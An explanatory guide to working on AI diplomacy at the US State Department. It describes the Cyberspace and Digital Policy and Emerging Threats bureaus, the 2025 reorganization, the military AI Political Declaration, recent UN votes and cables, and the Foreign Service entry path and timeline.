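# Working on AI diplomacy at the US State Department

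## Which State Department offices work on AI

The State Department conducts US relations with other governments and international organizations. AI diplomacy is the part of this work that deals with how governments and companies develop, trade, use and regulate artificial intelligence. It includes talks on military uses of AI, efforts to win foreign markets for American technology, disputes over other countries' digital rules, and responses to hostile states that use AI in cyberattacks.

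As of December 2026, two bureaus do most of the State Department's work on AI. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) deals with AI mainly as a matter of commerce, technical standards and technology policy, while the Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) deals with it as a danger to national security. Until 2025, CDP was responsible for much of the work ET now does.

The department groups most of its bureaus into "families", each led by an under secretary who answers to the Secretary of State and the Secretary's deputies. An assistant secretary or an ambassador at large heads a bureau, and deputy assistant secretaries supervise the offices inside it. Much of the argument about AI since 2025 concerns this chain of command, because bureaus in different families have no common superior below the deputy secretary.

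### Foreign Service, civil service and political appointees

Foreign Service Officers (FSOs) are generalist diplomats who rotate between posts abroad and Washington, usually every two or three years. An FSO may spend one tour on AI and the next on visas. Rank doesn't depend on the position, so an officer can move from an embassy's economic section to a cyber office in Washington and keep the same grade.

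Civil servants join the department to fill a particular job, mostly in Washington. Their grade, such as GS-13 on the government's general pay scale, comes with the job. They can stay with one subject for decades. Liesyl Franz, who supervised CDP's cybersecurity offices until July 2025, had more than 20 years of experience in cyber policy and belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service.

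Political appointees normally change with the administration. CDP's first head, Nathaniel Fick, a retired Marine officer and technology executive, left in January 2025 when President Biden's term ended.

The mix of Foreign Service and civil service positions varies by office. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), the reorganization plan it sent to Congress that May, gave 32 Foreign Service and 20 civil service positions to the four offices that handle relations with sub-Saharan African countries. Technical offices have more use for specialists who stay, and the 2025 layoffs fell heavily on that group.

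### CDP and the Special Envoy's office before 2025

CDP opened in April 2022, five years after the department had closed its previous cyber office. In the meantime, three administrations had argued over how the department should handle cyber policy, according to Politico Pro's *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*. The department wanted to bring its scattered cyber work and the leadership of that work into a single unit, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. CDP's head reported to the deputy secretary of state, who ranks above the under secretaries.

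The bureau had two main divisions. International Information and Communications Policy dealt with internet governance, technical standards and the digital economy. International Cyberspace Security coordinated responses to cyberattacks and promoted rules for how states should behave online. Smaller units managed foreign aid for digital projects and promoted internet freedom.

The diplomats could offer the aid to other countries. Brian Street, an FSO who was CDP's deputy director for communications and congressional relations, described how this worked in *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, an account that a former colleague of his published under the name notsoforeignpolicy. Chinese suppliers sold network equipment to developing countries at low prices, and CDP paid part of the cost of alternatives, often from European firms such as Nokia. The bureau also helped train other diplomats through a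 course on cyberspace and digital policy that began in 2022.

GAO reported that, well before the reorganization, CDP had trouble hiring staff, getting the right expertise, and clarifying its role relative to other agencies. Roles were hard to define because several agencies deliberately share responsibility for cyber policy.

After CDP opened, Congress wrote the bureau and its post of ambassador at large into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. The bureau must therefore have a Senate-confirmed head with the rank of ambassador. Much of the wording came from the Cyber Diplomacy Act, a bipartisan bill.

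On 3 January 2023 the department opened a second office that worked on AI, the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which reported to the Secretary. According to the State Department's announcement, *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), its task was to develop and coordinate foreign policy on AI, biotechnology, advanced computing and quantum information. It was a small center of expertise that worked alongside the bureaus.

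By the end of 2024, several units were responsible for emerging technology: CDP, the Special Envoy, the Science and Technology Adviser to the Secretary, the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation in the environment and science bureau, and the Office of Emerging Security Challenges in the arms control bureau. The number of units gave some support to the argument that the department had too many technology offices.

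### The 2025 reorganization and layoffs

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a department-wide reorganization on 22 April 2025. The plan would cut the number of bureaus and offices from 734 to 602, according to *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025). CDP would move down a level, reporting to the under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats would report to the under secretary for arms control and international security.

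Under the May notification, the department would close the Special Envoy's office, the Science and Technology Adviser's office and the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, and give their functions to CDP under a new deputy assistant secretary for critical and emerging technologies. The Office of Emerging Security Challenges and CDP's three cybersecurity offices would move to ET. The plan would have made CDP the department's science and technology bureau, with less security work and more AI work.

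The layoffs then removed many of the people who were supposed to make that work. A district court had blocked the layoffs, but the Supreme Court lifted the block in July, and on 11 July the department dismissed about 1,350 people. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that CDP lost between nine and eleven people. They included five of the eight who worked on bilateral and regional affairs, two in the strategy office, and Franz, whose dismissal was not yet final because senior executives can appeal. The department also reassigned the bureau's acting head, Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat.

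The department dismissed all five civil servants in the Special Envoy's office. Some FSOs remained, with no clear assignment. A former official said in Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* that CDP had expected to receive AI specialists and quantum scientists with doctorates from the closing offices, but the layoffs had largely emptied those offices first.

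Foreign Service status did not by itself protect people from dismissal. The two people dismissed from CDP's strategy office were FSOs, and Street lost his job in the same reorganization. The risk depended on where a person was working. The State Department had exempted Americans posted overseas and staff on country desks in Washington, but an officer on a tour in a technology office could be dismissed.

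CDP's units went to four places:

- International Cyberspace Security went to ET.
- International Information and Communications Policy stayed in CDP, as did the team that manages foreign aid for cyber projects.
- The strategy and communications staff went to the office of the economic under secretary.
- The Coordinator for Digital Freedom's office in effect closed, and many of its staff joined the under secretary for public diplomacy.

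### The structure in December 2026

On paper, CDP inherited the Special Envoy's work. The department's chart of the planned bureau has an Office of Emerging and Critical Technology Policy, an office for science and technology investment, innovation and cooperation, and a unit for bilateral and multilateral affairs. The technology policy office best fits the Special Envoy's remit, though the chart omits the deputy assistant secretary whom the plan's text put in charge of the subject. The civil servants who had done the work were gone by mid-July 2025, so the office took over their responsibilities largely without a working team. There is no public record of how far it has rebuilt the expertise.

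In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 2026, the nominee to lead CDP put AI first in a list of technologies that will shape economic and military power (*Statement of Adam Cassady*, 2026). Most of the tasks Cassady described for the bureau were commercial: securing supply chains, promoting trusted suppliers, influencing international standards, and opposing foreign regulation and data-storage rules that hold back American companies. Someone who joins CDP to work on AI can expect to spend much of their time on market access and standards.

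ET took almost a year to set up, and the plan changed in that time. The department formally notified Congress of the bureau's creation in March 2026. Under the 2025 notification, the bureau was to have four offices, and its remit included AI, lethal autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without a human decision), the militarization of space and engineered bioweapons. One chart labeled it the "Bureau of Emerging Technology". According to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*, the bureau opened with five offices: Cybersecurity, Critical Infrastructure Security, Disruptive Technology, Space Security and Threat Assessment. AI most likely belongs to the Office of Disruptive Technology, since the department's spokesman, Tommy Pigott, referred at the launch to "the misuse of disruptive technology like AI and quantum".

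Anny Vu, a career diplomat who had recently been the senior American official at the embassy in China, led the Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) at its launch. The bureau reports to Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, and focuses on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist organizations. The department had not disclosed the bureau's budget or staff numbers at launch, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*.

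Three other bureaus handle parts of the subject. The Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, in DiNanno's family, was formed by merging two older bureaus and has offices for technology protection and export controls. These matter for AI because exports of the most advanced chips are restricted, although the Commerce Department issues the licenses. DiNanno's family also covers military AI, the subject of a non-binding Political Declaration in 2023. The Bureau of Economic, Energy and Business Affairs, in the same family as CDP, covers trade negotiations, investment, and supplies of energy and critical minerals. The Bureau of International Organization Affairs manages American missions to the United Nations and its agencies, where other governments raise AI. The plan cut this bureau from ten offices to seven.

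The regional bureaus have also gained influence. The State Department wanted them to take over subject-matter policy from specialized bureaus "to the maximum extent possible", so a desk officer for a Gulf or Asian country may do as much AI diplomacy as someone with technology in the job title. By contrast, the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology runs the department's own computer systems, including those that use AI, and its jobs involve little negotiation with other governments.

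| Office | AI subject | Kind of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) | Technology policy, standards, market access | Political appointee at the head; civil servants and FSOs |
| Emerging Threats (ET) | Hostile uses of AI, cyberattacks | Career diplomat at the head at launch; civil servants and FSOs |
| Arms Control and Nonproliferation | Technology protection, export controls | Civil servants and FSOs |
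| Economic, Energy and Business Affairs | Trade, investment, energy and minerals | Civil servants and FSOs |
| International Organization Affairs | AI in UN bodies | Civil servants and FSOs; ambassadors at some missions |
| Regional bureaus and embassies | AI in relations with particular countries | Largely FSOs, with civil servants in Washington |

### The new ambassador

CDP had no confirmed head for more than a year and a half, until the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady as ambassador at large on 7 August 2026. The vote was 51 to 47, on a package of more than 70 nominees. Only Fick had held the post before. Cassady came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, and had earlier worked at the Federal Communications Commission.

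The law guarantees that the post exists, but the post no longer has its former reach. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, judged it unclear how much influence Cassady would have, and Nextgov/FCW's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* described the ambassador's remit as "not entirely clear". Fick confronted Chinese officials over intrusions into American infrastructure. The staff who prepared that kind of work now report to DiNanno, so the ambassador has to draw on another under secretary's bureau to raise a cyberattack with a foreign government.

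Cassady has also said little about whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China, the AI question that divides Washington most sharply. When asked at the April hearing, the nominee had no strong view yet and promised to develop one "very, very quickly".

### The dispute over splitting the work

Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical". Painter argued that the subjects depend on each other. Responding to a serious cyberattack on a partner country, for example, requires people who understand the attack, people who can send aid, and people who know the country's telecommunications policy. They shared one boss in the old CDP but are now split between two families, and Painter expects turf wars and conflicting policies. Painter added that foreign governments and companies had praised having one place to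 go. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive in April 2025 that the plan would recreate "the exact problems" that CDP was partly meant to solve.

In making its case, the department told Congress that 25 years of growth had left it with offices whose mandates were unclear or overlapped, and that this slowed its response to crises. In July 2025 a spokesperson added that many of the offices due to close had outlived their purpose or were "simply duplicative".

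That reasoning explains some of the changes much better than others. Folding the Special Envoy's office and two science offices into CDP reduced the number of offices that dealt with AI, and it would have been a real consolidation if the specialists had moved too. Dividing CDP increased that number, which the department's general statements about overlap do not explain. The administration may have divided it to put security matters under one under secretary and commercial matters under another. AI is hard to split that way because the same chips and models are both exports and military assets.

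The critics also have interests of their own. Painter ran an earlier version of the cyber office, Street lost a job, and several of the officials who predicted failure spoke anonymously in the week of the layoffs. Their forecasts remain hard to check from outside. Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026) reports that a former cyber diplomat was still warning in March 2026 that ET "may conflict" with the existing structure.

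Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Computer Weekly that placing ET in the arms control family was "the right instinct", because it puts cyber operations, AI and space in the same strategic discussion as conventional and nuclear weapons. But Krell doubted that diplomats could keep pace with the threats, and wanted to see whether the bureau would get enough resources. Kimball, writing before ET opened, pointed out that the arms control under secretary, whose work now includes AI, would go from overseeing three bureaus to five, including counterterrorism and narcotics, and would have less time for each.

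Congress could still intervene. Painter says the split is "the opposite of what was mandated" in the 2023 defense act, and notsoforeignpolicy wants lawmakers to enforce the act and reverse the split. The department told Congress in 2025 that it did not plan to ask for changes to the law.

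## What the work involves, from the 2023 military AI declaration to 2026

Most AI diplomacy is work on texts, such as international declarations, UN resolutions and talking points for embassies. Staff generally settle a position inside the US government first, then try to persuade other governments to accept it.

### How the department makes and delivers a position

1. An action officer, the FSO or civil servant responsible for the subject, writes a draft.
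2. The officer sends the draft to every office with a stake in it for clearance, meaning formal consent. On military AI these would normally include the department's lawyers, the regional bureaus and the Pentagon. Each can ask for changes or refuse to clear. Superiors take up disputes that the officers can't settle, and the National Security Council staff at the White House can take up disputes between agencies.
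3. A more senior official approves the final version, and the department sends it to embassies as a cable, an official message with instructions. Cables from Washington carry the Secretary's name, although the Secretary personally reads few of them.
4. An embassy officer asks for a meeting at the foreign ministry and makes the points in person. Diplomats call this a démarche. The officer often leaves a written version behind.
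5. The embassy reports the reply in its own cable and adds a comment on what may lie behind it. The action officer then decides whether to propose a change of wording, another approach or a call from someone more senior.

Issuing démarches is a routine part of the work. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told senators that the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation had issued over 100 to stop shipments that could help hostile actors build missiles.

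A junior officer has the most freedom at the start and the end of this process. In Washington, colleagues usually edit a first draft instead of replacing it, so its author decides much of what the argument will be about. At an embassy, the officer can choose whom to see, which points to stress and which local examples to use. The officer also writes the first account of the reply.

Diplomats must follow their instructions on matters of substance. An embassy officer can't offer a concession, leave out a point because it is awkward, or say how the United States will vote before Washington has decided. A delegate at a conference may bring fallback wording that other agencies have approved, but needs new instructions to go beyond it.

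Clearance also makes American texts repetitive, because offices readily approve wording they have approved before and drafters reuse it. The Political Declaration on military AI began with reused wording.

### The Political Declaration

The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance led the work and issued the first text on 16 February 2023. Bonnie Jenkins, then under secretary for arms control and international security, announced it in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The text listed 12 sets of best practices. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, these practices turned principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted into a proposal for other countries.

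No other country had publicly endorsed the Declaration when the note appeared in October 2023. According to Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, American diplomats had spent the intervening months revising the text with possible partners, mostly haggling over single words. The revised text called for "proactive" instead of "deliberate" steps against bias, which Depp saw as a promise to address bias before it appears. A simpler explanation is that NATO's principles already used "proactive", so many of the partners had approved the word before.

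Other changes were more substantial. The February text required only that a country's defense staff be able to audit how its military AI systems were built. The new text required that the methods and data also be transparent to them. The partners added a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking.

The United States also removed the clause on nuclear weapons to gain signatures. The February text had called for human "control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. Depp reports that many countries without nuclear weapons objected because they thought that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate.

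Depp also writes that the partners dropped a promise to keep talking, but the final text commits endorsing states to "pursue continued discussions". Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the full text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration.

The November text has ten measures, which cover all military uses of AI, from weapons to payroll. The main ones ask states to:

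- take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that use complies with international law
- have senior officials oversee systems whose failure could have grave consequences
- train the people who use the systems or approve their use
- give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously throughout its life
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

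Endorsing states also promised to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out.

States agreed to the Declaration in large part because of its qualifying words. They are to "minimize" bias because, as Steene and Jenks explain, no one can eliminate it. The text refers to "unintended" bias because a military may want some kinds. For example, software that screens officers for promotion might deliberately favor those with language skills. The transparency measure applies only to a country's own defense staff, so it gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. An action officer working on such a text has to know which interest each qualifier protects and which agency will object if it is removed.

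Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the revised Declaration. The number reached 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023) and 51 by early January. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, said the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects" (DefenseScoop, *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration*, 2024). More than half were European, but Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic had also joined.

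### The 2024 plenary and its working groups

On 19 and 20 March 2024, the State Department and the Pentagon held the first plenary meeting at the University of Maryland. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, and 54 endorsing states after one joined during the meeting. Of the countries present, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers.

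Mallory Stewart of the State Department, whose bureau was by then called Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability, opened the meeting, and a Pentagon official gave the closing keynote. The Pentagon supplied much of the technical content, including a demonstration of its online toolkit for checking AI projects against ethical principles. Many countries, including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, described how they were developing policies to carry out the measures.

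The participants then set up three working groups, which were to collect views for a second conference in 2025. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes how they divided the measures:

| Group | Leaders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, documentation, appropriate care by staff |
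| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior oversight, unintended bias |

The American officials chose the most technical group for themselves because they thought the United States had most to offer there.

### What happened to the Declaration after 2024

The process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* also treats the Declaration's training and support for other countries as past work that the REAIM summits might take over.

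No public document clearly assigns responsibility for the Declaration to an office. Stewart's bureau became part of the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation in the 2025 reorganization, so that bureau would be the natural place for the work. But the Bureau of Emerging Threats leads on AI threats to national security and, in DiNanno's words, on "promoting American AI security as the international gold standard". DiNanno described both bureaus' work to senators in March 2026 without mentioning the Declaration. Anyone joining either bureau to work on the Declaration may want to ask first whether anyone is still working on it.

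The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding set of 20 principles at the summit. The United States had endorsed the outcome documents of the first two summits but played little part in this one and didn't sign. Several people at the summit told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

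The number of endorsers later rose to 45, according to the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They include Norway and the Philippines, the two countries that Depp had urged American diplomats to recruit for the Political Declaration in 2024. Like the United States, China did not endorse the A Coruña declaration, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that this was the first REAIM document without either country's support.

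### Was the Declaration worth the effort?

Campaigners for a treaty disliked the Declaration from the start. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a legal ban on autonomous weapons, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine treaty talks. The Declaration bans no weapons and creates no legal duties. The United States intended this because it opposes a binding agreement and wants to remain free to develop autonomous weapons.

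The Declaration's defenders replied that a weapons ban would not cover most military uses of AI. Steene and Jenks point out that the Declaration also applies to software that helps commanders make decisions or analyzes intelligence, and that the laws of war bind every state anyway. Their point about scope is a good one, because a commander who trusts a faulty list of targets can kill civilians without using an autonomous weapon.

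Efforts to reach a treaty had also produced little. A group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, and any member can block its decisions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found that the group was still divided at the end of 2025 over what to regulate and whether new rules were needed.

The defenders had less evidence that the Declaration changed what armed forces do. Madeline Mortelmans, the Pentagon official who closed the plenary, said it was "not just a piece of paper" and that the aim was to help countries meet its standards. But the governments that briefed the plenary were still developing their policies, and there were about ten months for follow-up work before the administration changed.

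The work stopped partly because the Declaration depended on the United States alone to convene the meetings. REAIM is also non-binding, but it survived the American withdrawal because other governments ran it, so legal form doesn't fully explain what happened to the Declaration. Sharing leadership of the working groups was a first step toward reducing the dependence on one country, but it came late.

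China and Russia never endorsed the Declaration, and dropping the nuclear clause didn't persuade China to join. Depp concedes that talking only to countries that already agree "does little to change behavior". Stewart argued that the process was useful because governments could discuss practical problems privately. Allies also have to operate together, and a country that considers an American system unsafe may refuse to work with it. The Declaration helped the US manage its alliances but did very little to restrain its rivals.

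### From leading at the United Nations to voting no

The same week as the plenary, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It passed by consensus, so China and Russia went along with it. A senior official told reporters that leaving out military uses was "a purposeful choice" to make consensus possible.

The two negotiations called for different skills. The Declaration's drafters could write for countries that broadly agreed with them and add others later. Diplomats at the UN had to find wording that no member would vote against, so their text was more general and had a much wider audience.

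Since 2025 American diplomats have mostly used the UN to oppose new work on AI governance. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered that October, rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. In December the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, having supported the previous year's version. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voting against it.

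The resolution was modest, arranging three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States' *Explanation of vote* warned that this "risks starting down" a path toward global control of the technology and of American forces. It also welcomed engagement on the subject "outside the UN". That would leave room to revive something like the Declaration, though there is no public sign of an attempt.

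The Assembly also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations record. The United States, Britain and France voted against the measure. All three had earlier jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, so the vote is poor evidence that they had abandoned the principle. RSIS offers a more likely reason, which is that nuclear powers don't want others to set conditions on their arsenals.

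Much of this work is line-by-line editing. In the speech explaining its vote on military AI, the American delegation joined the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution but rejected five passages of a related report and complained about its references to gender and to the UN's development goals. An officer in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, or at the mission in New York, has to find such passages, seek instructions on them and write the objections.

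On civilian AI, the UN General Assembly set the terms in August 2025 for a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, later attacked the UN's wider plans. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026) argued that encouraging all countries to build their own computers, data and models would keep them a generation behind.

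### The cables of 2026

Helberg's argument soon became part of embassies' instructions. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic suspended the models worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month, but European politicians had already concluded that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology they relied on.

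On 16 July Secretary Rubio sent diplomats around the world a cable with talking points against this idea. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech* carries the report by Reuters, which obtained the cable. Diplomats were to say that "There is no government 'magic button'" and that a 30-day testing period before releasing a powerful model isn't a kill switch. They were also to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, which the cable defined broadly to include limits on American firms' market access, data-storage requirements, network fees and local rules on content moderation. Where governments wanted their own AI, diplomats were to promote American products as the best available and describe building rivals from scratch as a waste of time and money.

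The talking points largely didn't address critics' main complaint, the June ban. The cable didn't mention the ban specifically or name Anthropic. An officer in Brussels who is asked about the ban can point out that it lasted only weeks, but can't call it a mistake or promise that it won't happen again.

The department also offers countries a place in an American-led AI supply chain as an alternative to building everything themselves. Helberg leads this effort, called Pax Silica, a series of agreements begun in December 2025 that covers the supply chain from minerals to chips and data centers. Japan and South Korea were among the first partners. Diplomats have to identify what each partner can contribute, negotiate the text and then look for actual investments.

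Diplomats also receive instructions on vocabulary. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake and that government documents would use "super intelligence". The same day Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary, ordered staff in the international organizations bureau to change every reference "in our documents and positions", according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). American representatives used the new term at the Security Council the next day.

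In October a cable extended the rule across the department, to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that it exempted legal language and historical records. Drafters must follow the rule in American documents, but joint texts are harder because other governments still write "artificial intelligence" and may see no reason to change.

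### What other parts of the government decide

The June ban illustrates the limits of the State Department's role. The White House made the decision and diplomats had to deal with the reaction. When Reuters asked the White House about the July cable, it referred the questions to the State Department. On most AI matters another part of the government controls the policy or has the technical knowledge:

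| AI matter | Who leads | What the State Department does |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign access to the most advanced models | White House | Explains the policy and reports reactions |
| Export licenses for advanced chips | Commerce Department | Advises on licenses; asks allies to adopt similar controls |
| Use of AI by US forces | Pentagon | Negotiates with other governments on common practices |
| Testing of models and technical standards | Commerce Department, with companies | Represents the United States in intergovernmental standards bodies |
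| Trade talks on digital rules | US Trade Representative | Lobbies through embassies; supports the talks |
| Supply-chain partnerships | State Department's economic under secretary | Negotiates the agreements with partners |
| UN resolutions on AI | State Department, within the president's policy | Drafts, negotiates, votes and explains the vote |

The president also handles the most important relationship, the one with China, directly. AI was expected to be a key topic when the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026. For a summit like this, State Department staff write briefing papers and proposed language, and the White House decides how much of that material the president will use.

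## Entering through the Foreign Service

The Foreign Service fills most embassy jobs that involve AI and many of those in Washington, but it mainly recruits generalists. Nobody can apply at entry level to work on AI. A new officer will probably wait five to seven years for a post that involves much AI work.

### Who can apply, and how selection works

The State Department accepts American citizens who are at least 20 and under 60 and are willing to serve anywhere in the world. They don't need a degree or a foreign language. When the department recruited mid-career officers in 2024, it applied the upper age limit on the day of appointment, so an applicant in their late fifties could turn 60 before the process is complete.

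When candidates register for the entrance test, they choose one of five career tracks: consular, economic, management, political or public diplomacy. According to the State Department, this choice determines the type of work they will do for most of their career. The economic track is the best fit for work on market access, technical standards and supply chains. Political officers are more likely to handle military AI and UN votes, and public diplomacy officers explain American policy to foreign audiences.

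Selection has five steps:

1. **The Foreign Service Officer Test (FSOT).** This multiple-choice exam covers US government, history and society, world history and geography, economics, and math and statistics. It also tests English, including reading comprehension, and logical reasoning. The department scheduled it quarterly in 2026, with registration opening a month before each test.
2. **The Oral Assessment.** Despite the name, it has a written part as well as an oral one. It assesses general knowledge, analysis and negotiation.
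3. **Medical and security clearances.** Officers need a Top Secret clearance. Investigators examine foreign contacts, among other things, so someone who has worked closely with researchers abroad may wait longer.
4. **The final review panel.** Officials examine the complete file and decide whether the candidate is suitable.
5. **The register.** Successful candidates join a ranked list, from which the State Department hires according to its needs. A candidate can pass every stage and never receive an offer.

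In 2023 the State Department estimated that getting from the test to the register took at least 18 months, and sometimes months longer. That estimate predates the current process.

The department's recruitment page gives no pass rates, number of offers or starting salary for officers. New officers have usually started between grades FP-06 and FP-04 (the numbers fall as rank rises). The nearest guide to their pay is a job advertisement for technical staff on the same scale. *Diplomatic Technology Officer* (2026), posted on the job board of NSEP, a federal scholarship program, offered $66,810 to $121,080 for recruits at FP-05 and FP-04.

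### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The State Department's *Foreign Service Officer Handout October 2023* describes an earlier system in which the test was offered three times a year and each person could take it once a year. Candidates also wrote personal narratives, which were short essays about their experience. The Qualifications Evaluation Panel then ranked their files, and a poor test score did not automatically eliminate anyone.

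The department announced a new test in September 2025 and first held it from 18 to 25 October, according to FEDmanager's *State Department Launches New Foreign Service Officer Test; Retakes Required* (2025). A logic section replaced the situational judgment section, which had asked candidates how they would handle problems at work. The department also dropped the personal narratives. Candidates who had passed the old test and were waiting for an offer had to take the new one.

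The department said the new test better matched the skills diplomats need. A senior official told the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, that Secretary Rubio was restoring a system based on talent instead of affirmative action.

The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' professional association and union, objected most strongly to the retakes. AFSA (2025) called them an "abrupt, retroactive change" that was unfair to people who had already met every requirement. If the department thought the old test had selected the wrong people, it had a reason to test them again. But the retakes also showed future candidates that a place on the register may not last.

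A second set of changes followed on 1 April 2026. CBS News' *State Department overhauls Foreign Service Officer Test* reports that the department removed questions it said tested agreement with diversity, equity and inclusion policies. The department replaced the Qualifications Evaluation Panel with a written exam because it considers clear prose and critical thinking essential. It also rewrote A-100, the orientation course for new officers, to include lectures on diplomatic history and "America First" foreign policy, along with training in negotiation and public speaking.

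In *State Department Reform Plan Raises More Questions Than Answers* (2026), the union AFSA welcomed the return of recruitment but replied that orientation had long covered history and negotiation. It saw a greater risk that ideology would now enter the selection process. It also defended the panel, which had helped identify people with international experience and speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Farsi.

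There is little public evidence so far that the test itself has become partisan. Kimmins (2026), in *Secret Trump Loyalty Test for U.S. Diplomats Revealed*, quotes one unnamed test-taker who reported being asked about Ronald Reagan's tax cuts and the achievements of Mike Pompeo, Secretary of State in Trump's first term. The test-taker suspected that the department wanted particular answers. But Reagan's tax cuts are an ordinary topic in American history, and one person's impression can't show how the department scores the test.

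For AI specialists, the loss of the essays and the panel matters more. Candidates with a doctorate in machine learning could once describe their research in an essay, which a panel would consider before the oral assessment. They get no credit for that research on the new test, although its logic and statistics questions may suit people with technical training.

AFSA also reports that the department has ended its Diplomats in Residence program, which placed experienced officers around the country to advise applicants. Older official guidance still directs candidates to these officers.

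### From the first posting to work on AI

The department chooses an officer's first two assignments, which normally last two years each. New officers in every track usually spend at least one of those years on consular work, much of it interviewing visa applicants.

Career candidates must also show proficiency in at least one foreign language before they receive a commission as an FSO, under personnel rules that the State Department (2026) updated in July. The department can combine intensive language training with either of the first two tours.

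New officers are on probation until they receive tenure, generally within five years. The only criterion for tenure is whether they have shown the potential to serve effectively over a normal career. Knowledge of AI may help an officer do well in a particular job, but tenure boards don't look for specialists.

From the third tour, officers bid for posts, competing with colleagues for advertised vacancies. This is usually their first real chance to seek a job in the cyberspace bureau (CDP), the Bureau of Emerging Threats or an embassy section with a large technology portfolio. The department expects officers who want to reach the senior ranks to serve in at least two bureaus after tenure, with a mix of posts at home and abroad.

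The timeline below follows an imaginary technology analyst who registers in January 2027, passes everything on the first attempt and receives an offer fairly quickly. All dates are estimates.

| Date | Step | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Registers and chooses the economic track | Assumes that quarterly testing continues, with a test in February |
| February 2027 | Takes the FSOT | Same assumption |
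| Summer 2027 | Passes the Oral Assessment | A guess; the recruitment page gives no interval |
| August 2028 | Joins the register | The official 2023 minimum of 18 months after the test |
| January 2029 | Starts orientation | Assumes five months on the register |
| October 2029 | Begins a consular tour abroad | Assumes nine months of orientation, language and job training |
| December 2031 | Begins a second tour, in an embassy's economic section | A normal two-year tour, then leave and travel |
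| 2032 or 2033 | Receives tenure | Within five years of joining |
| 2033 | Bids for a third tour | Assumes that bidding starts some months before the move |
| Early 2034 | Starts an AI job at CDP | Assumes a suitable vacancy and a successful bid |

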